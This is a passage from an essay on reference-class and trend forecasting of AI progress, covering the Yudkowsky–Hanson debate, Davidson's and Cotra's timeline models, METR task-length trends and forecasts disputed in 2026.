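| Yudkowsky | Huge changes in how optimisation works | The origin of life, and the start of human design | A break so large that forecasts of continuity look absurd |

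Yudkowsky wrote that, whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one of these classes and not the others. He preferred to make weak predictions from causes rather than choose a reference class at all.

The classes conflict less than they appear to in the table, because they are useful for different questions. taw's class consists of predictions, and could be used to judge how far to trust someone who predicts that the world will be transformed. The other two consist of events, and could be used to estimate what such a transformation would be like if it came. Hanson had used both kinds, a class of predictions in 2005 and a class of events in 2008.

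taw's figure is the weakest of the three. Readers pointed out at once that the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world. Even a perfect record of failure would not justify a probability of zero. If all of 50 similar prophecies had failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 6% by the usual 95% standard. taw listed no prophecies, so even that calculation has to assume a number.

Yudkowsky's post explains why the outside view works for homework. He imagined hundreds of records of students who had finished their homework much later than they predicted. When a new student makes the same prediction, we expect the same result and can reasonably stop listening to explanations of why this time is different. This works because the new case is as similar to the past cases as they are to each other, like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. In his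 view, self-improving AI fails this test because it differs from farming and industry far more than homework assignments differ from one another.

Yudkowsky objected to looking at four growth modes and then ignoring arguments about how self-improving AI would work. He argued that nothing in the experiments on students shows that one should stop there.

A commenter reminded Yudkowsky that the evidence for the outside view extends somewhat beyond homework. Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on political questions, and that experts committed to a single grand theory did particularly badly. Yudkowsky had not read Tetlock's book and suspected that someone had built the models in hindsight. Tetlock's result gives some reason to distrust confident causal stories about politics, but the questions he studied have far more precedents than AI does.

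Hanson replied under the post that the description was unfair. He said he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, had offered much more than one projection, and had never tried to end the discussion. He agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, from forecasts based on surface features that many people have found useful to forecasts that use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. He thought the question was how well grounded those concepts are, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had much of a track record.

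Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but maintained that he had done so in the June 2008 post. Yudkowsky asked what anyone is supposed to do after being told that the other side's concepts are closer to the surface. He proposed listing the underlying events without labels and seeing how much they imply about AI. Hanson suggested discussing the reliability, ambiguity and track record of each side's concepts, and Yudkowsky said he had no problem with that.

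They still disagreed about how people choose reference classes. Hanson had said that the obvious outside view of meeting aliens came from previous contact between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson did not instead use the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances. He said Hanson relied on much the same reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with humans. He suspected that in such cases people decide on the answer first and then search for a class that supports it.

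### When the structure changes

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated his objection in economists' terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report reprinted in the book of the debate. He drew on the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical relationship found in past data can break down when policy changes, because it depends on how people behaved under the old policy. For example, unemployment may tend to be low when inflation is high, but if a government deliberately raises inflation, people may come to expect it and unemployment may stay where it was.

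Applied to AI, the argument is that every record of economic growth and technical progress comes from a world in which human brains did the thinking. If machines take over that work, even long-standing patterns in those records may not continue. This argument is better than the general complaint about surface analogies because it identifies which cause would change.

The objection that trends can break when the underlying structure changes is strongest against forecasts that extend a single trend, such as Moore's law, past the arrival of machines that can do research. It is weaker against Hanson's forecast, because his reference class consists of structural changes. Farming changed how people lived at least as much as a new monetary policy does, yet in his preferred model the speed-ups in growth were of similar size. But farmers and factory owners had much the same brains as hunters, so we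 cannot learn from the two best-documented transitions what happens when minds change.

### What each standard allows

Yudkowsky's standard restrains optimism about dates because it forbids giving any for AI. It gives much less protection against a wrong qualitative forecast. It lets a forecaster rely on causal reasoning when the evidence is extremely lopsided, but Phaecrinon himself says that recognising such cases strains one's rationality. The curriculum team also thought the evidence was on its side. Phaecrinon calls managers fools if they declare their software unlike all other software, and says nothing can be done about them.

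Another reader complained that a prediction without a date can never be refuted. Yudkowsky answered that he could not make up numbers and should not pretend to know when AI would begin to improve itself. His answer is honest, but it gives others little way to check his judgement before that happens.

As a partial remedy, a commenter on the dialogue suggested separating the question of how powerful AI can be from the question of how much progress a small team will make towards it. Many small teams have attempted hard research problems, so the second question has a usable reference class even if the first does not. Even when a technology is new, then, it can be possible to take an outside view of the people building it, their schedule and their budget. This would have been a relevant check on Yudkowsky's own Singularity Institute.

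Under Hanson's standard, forecasters should not drop cases or variables because of how they would change the answer, which he said in 2005 may bias the result. But people who argue about AI usually know which answer a reference class will give before they propose it, so this rule is hard to enforce. Hanson later advised preferring concepts with a good track record, but that requires past forecasts that used them, and nobody used the first two growth transitions to forecast the third. Regression also can't adjust for the many ways the transitions differ, because there are only three or four of them.

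Hanson therefore had no general rule for choosing the class, but he did say what would change his mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asked for examples of single innovations that had greatly improved a whole system, and said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him. Both kinds of evidence concern how intelligence works, which is what Yudkowsky had wanted to argue about.

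## Outside views in AI forecasts since 2020

By 2021 many people who argued about AI used "outside view" for methods that had little in common with Fox's recollection of other curriculum teams. Someone told Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, that nobody had ever seen artificial general intelligence arrive, so anyone trying to understand it had to use outside views. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as a person.) Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because an outside view works best when there are many past cases.

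In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed from memory what people had meant by the term in hundreds of conversations. Some meant reference-class forecasting. Others meant extending a trend, averaging several methods by intuition, shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, deferring to surveys or markets, or doubting a claim because it sounded like science fiction. His list for "inside view" also varied widely, from detailed causal models to trusting a few well-chosen people.

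Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. His main complaint was that the good reputation of reference classes had led people to trust the other methods that shared the name. A planner who looks up past overruns and adds the average is using data, whereas someone who doubles an AI forecast because "things take longer than people expect" has chosen the factor by intuition. He recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead.

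One critical reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful and thought misuse was a poor reason to drop a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". The reviewer said that, in their experience, the slogan "taboo the outside view" had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that others had found it helpful. Another reader agreed that the term "outside view" had overstated the strength of Hanson's growth forecast, but kept using it for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning about mechanisms.

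Using "outside view" in the broad sense is harmless as long as nobody treats the term as evidence that a forecast is reliable. The evidence on student essays and railway budgets concerns completed cases, and it does not support a forecast based merely on patterns.

### Davidson's four reference classes

Kokotajlo cited Tom Davidson, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, as a forecaster who did use reference classes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who knew only how much effort was going into AI each year and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

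Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple answer. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n straight failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years of failure that is 1/66, and the chance of success within the following 16 years is 20%. But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd.

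Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N. After n failures the yearly chance falls to 1/(N + n), and the arithmetic for the 16 years simplifies to:

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16/(N + 79)

He used four reference classes to choose N. The last column of the table applies the formula to his figures.

| Reference class | How Davidson reached a yearly chance | First-year chance | Chance by 2036 |
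|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes took a median of 75 years. He marked this down to a 25% chance of success within 100 years | About 1/300 (range 1/3,000 to 1/50) | 4.2% (0.5% to 12%) |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | He counted ten and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
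| Technologies that transformed work and society | He assumed two in history, more likely in years of faster progress | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Records of how long they stayed open | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He settled on 1/300, which gives 4%. He called all four arguments fairly weak and wrote that he had picked these classes because he could get a number out of them, not because they were the most relevant. The first class also, like the published textbooks, includes only successes, and the discount for fields that failed is a matter of judgement.

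Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, twice what the reference classes give, because he also counted trials in other ways. Defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort gives 8%, and defining it as a fixed percentage increase in the computing power behind the largest systems gives 15%. Both are higher than 4% because he expected the number of researchers and computing power to grow quickly, which would put many trials in the years before 2036. He gave these two versions and the 4% version a weight of 30% each and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. A simple weighted sum is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%, and his fuller calculation gives about the same result. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

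So even this forecast is only partly a reference-class forecast. The classes supply the starting chance, but half of the result comes from a projected trend in effort. Davidson offered it as a starting point, to be revised using evidence about AI itself. If AGI arrives before 2036, that will be only mild evidence against the 8%, since events with an 8% chance do happen and Davidson deliberately left out what people knew about how AI works.

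### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published the most influential AI forecast of the period in 2020. Kokotajlo had heard people call it both an inside view and an outside view. He could see why, since it is more detailed than extending a trend in economic growth but relies less on personal judgement than deferring to the head of an AI company.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the model worked and checks it against what has happened since. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI. She had no past case to consult, so she used biological comparisons, or *anchors*, such as the computing power of a human brain and the total computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how fast available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra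 computation. In the model, AGI arrives when available computation reaches the required amount. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

This is an inside view in Kahneman and Lovallo's terms, because the model doesn't use a class of completed cases. Its anchors are analogies with a causal explanation behind them, and its growth rates are trends.

The inputs can already be checked. Cotra's estimates, and those of a later model by Davidson, implied that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Alexander, it grew 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, whereas Cotra had assumed a factor of 1.3. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every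 16 months, equivalent to a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. She then assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where easy gains remain, than on easy ones, so the image classifier trend was a poor guide and her adjustment increased the error.

When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's later model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander takes some comfort from this, since correcting one or two numbers was enough to produce a forecast that now looks prescient. But so far the date agrees only with what many people in 2026 expect. The model will have succeeded if AGI arrives around 2030.

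### Combining several views

Cotra and Davidson both averaged over several guesses. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, had proposed something similar as a way out of reference class tennis. He advised forecasters to take many reference classes and models, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result with an inside view if they knew something specific about the case. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", so that nobody could end a discussion by announcing a single class. Kahneman's later advice to try several classes is close to Muehlhauser's first step.

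Combining several reference classes reduces the error from any one bad class, but forecasters still choose which classes to include and how much weight to give each. Kokotajlo complained that people blended inside and outside views using intuitive weights and wrongly believed the forecasting tournaments had taught them to do this.

Cotra's model shows a further limit, which is that averaging over anchors does not correct an error they all share. According to Alexander, the choice of anchors mattered little, because the date barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible. The important error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress, which all the anchors used. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the model was probably overconfident because it treated such inputs as fixed numbers rather than ranges.

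Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view is also less clear than he made it sound. The speed of single processors rose steadily for decades, until heat and power consumption stopped the increase in about 2004. He presented this as a case where physics was a better guide than the trend. A reader asked whether anyone had predicted the break in advance. A researcher working for Muehlhauser reviewed the chip industry's forecasts and found that the industry had identified the obstacles years ahead, with accurate dates. But in the same forecasts it kept projecting much faster chips until 2007. The researcher found people who had said that the trend might break, but nobody who had said that it would.

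### Trends against causal models in 2021

Late in 2021 Yudkowsky discussed AI progress at length with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Cotra joined them for part of it. The discussion revived Yudkowsky's old argument with Hanson, except that Christiano defended trends rather than reference classes. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy through fast but fairly continuous growth. He gave a causal reason: when many people compete to profit from a technology, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version before anyone builds a much better one. Yudkowsky answered that we cannot tell from smooth trends in money or computation when a new ability will appear. His example was that only humans went to the Moon, although their brains are not vastly larger than those of chimpanzees.

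Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that would distinguish their views before the final outcome. Yudkowsky had few to offer, because his model supported strong claims about where AI would end up but only weak ones about how it would get there. The old complaint that nobody can check the weak inside view in time therefore still applied.

They did find one question, which was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, somebody who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least two to one on questions of this kind. That is a modest shift, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

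In December Yudkowsky also attacked Cotra's model. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make her calculation irrelevant. He argued that if current methods were too slow to produce AGI before the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that existing methods improved faster than Cotra had projected and the new approach has not appeared. The models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024, might count as a new approach, but Alexander considers them too small a change. Either way, Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on knowing whether existing methods or a new approach would work, and in this respect his reasoning without numbers did better than Cotra's detailed calculation.

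Christiano's case also shows that people who believe in smooth trends need not predict late dates for advanced AI. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary of Christiano's current view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

### AI as a normal technology

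The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to Hanson's old position that AI resembles earlier changes. In a 2025 essay they argue that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that its effects will take decades to spread because people and organisations adapt slowly. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one of the two argues that the Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower, and that very capable AI will likewise be one part among many.

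These are analogies backed by a causal argument about adoption. Collecting the adoption times of many general-purpose technologies could turn the first into a reference-class forecast. That forecast would estimate how long a technology takes to spread after it works, whereas Cotra's estimates when AI will reach a given level.

### The length of tasks

The most widely cited trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, and measures each task's difficulty by how long the people took. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Extending this trend into the future is simple extrapolation and doesn't draw on a class of completed cases.

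Trend extrapolation has produced AI forecasts precise enough to check. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at an MIT research centre from about 2025, used a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks that models can complete. The trend implied that a model would complete a full day's intellectual work with 50% success in early 2027, and more reliably perhaps in 2028. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) was describing a doubling every four months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling multiplies task length by about 11 and a four-month doubling by 64.

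Whether the forecast was too cautious depends on the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a reconstruction from other benchmarks that puts the best models of September 2026 at 26.7 hours on METR's scale with 80% success. That is more than three working days and well ahead of the trend. But Naam focuses on data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own research work. For the same models, the METR-style estimate at 80% success is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

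Part of the gap may come from the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of the tasks in a real workplace are impossible as specified, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections readers raised. But a 33-fold gap is large, and Naam found that the internal figures also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted.

The growth rate in METR's trend is more reliable than the task lengths it reports. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast models improve on METR's kind of task,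 but a poor one for predicting when they will be able to do a particular job.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America.

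### From mathematics to AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

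Patel argues that AI research should be even easier to automate than mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, and there is little evidence that AI can ask deep new questions. AI companies mostly want methods that work, which they can test for. Much past progress in AI came from persistently combining existing ideas, which is what current models do best in mathematics.

This combines an analogy from a single field with a causal argument about why the two fields are alike. The conclusion depends mainly on the causal argument, which is open to dispute. A computer can check a proof easily, while an experiment on a large model takes time and computing power, and some research decisions take months to prove right or wrong. METR's useless evaluation designs are a small piece of evidence that AI will take longer to master the less checkable parts of AI research. In *Responding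 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that this is "not what I am seeing at all".

The results in mathematics also bear on Davidson's forecast. His rate of 1/170 a year, from the reference class with the best data, describes how quickly human mathematicians settled conjectures. It stopped being a useful guide once AI systems began to settle them by the hundred. This fits Yudkowsky's warning to Hanson that a long record can fail when something other than a human brain starts doing the thinking.

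### The disagreement in late 2026

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole staff of AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. It labels its methods much as *Taboo "Outside View"* recommended. Several extend a trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. A causal model of how automation speeds up research gives February 2027 after being adjusted to recent data. None of the methods uses a reference class. Their rough agreement is weak confirmation because they share much of their evidence, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

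That estimate had surprised them. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, but in their most aggressive model forecast, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability under 4%. They concluded that the model was wrong, rather than that something unlikely had happened, but they weren't sure where it was wrong.

The group's record also shows that a single check of a forecast settles little. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described the coming years in detail. In early 2026 the group graded the scenario and found that measured progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Ten months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues put AI's effect on the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. The two results are compatible because the first check mostly used benchmarks, computing power and revenue. But a reader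 who saw only one of them could have dismissed the scenario or considered it vindicated, depending on which one it was.

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects later dates than Kokotajlo. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the two disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself for long on a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too limited for high confidence. According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion in AI ability before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two men argue from different causal models of the same feedback loop, not from reference classes. Yudkowsky said people could settle this kind of dispute by arguing about the mechanism.

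Whether the explosion comes before 2029 will only partly settle the disagreement. If it does, the odds should move towards Kokotajlo's model by a factor of at least 2.5, and if it does not, they should move towards Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6.
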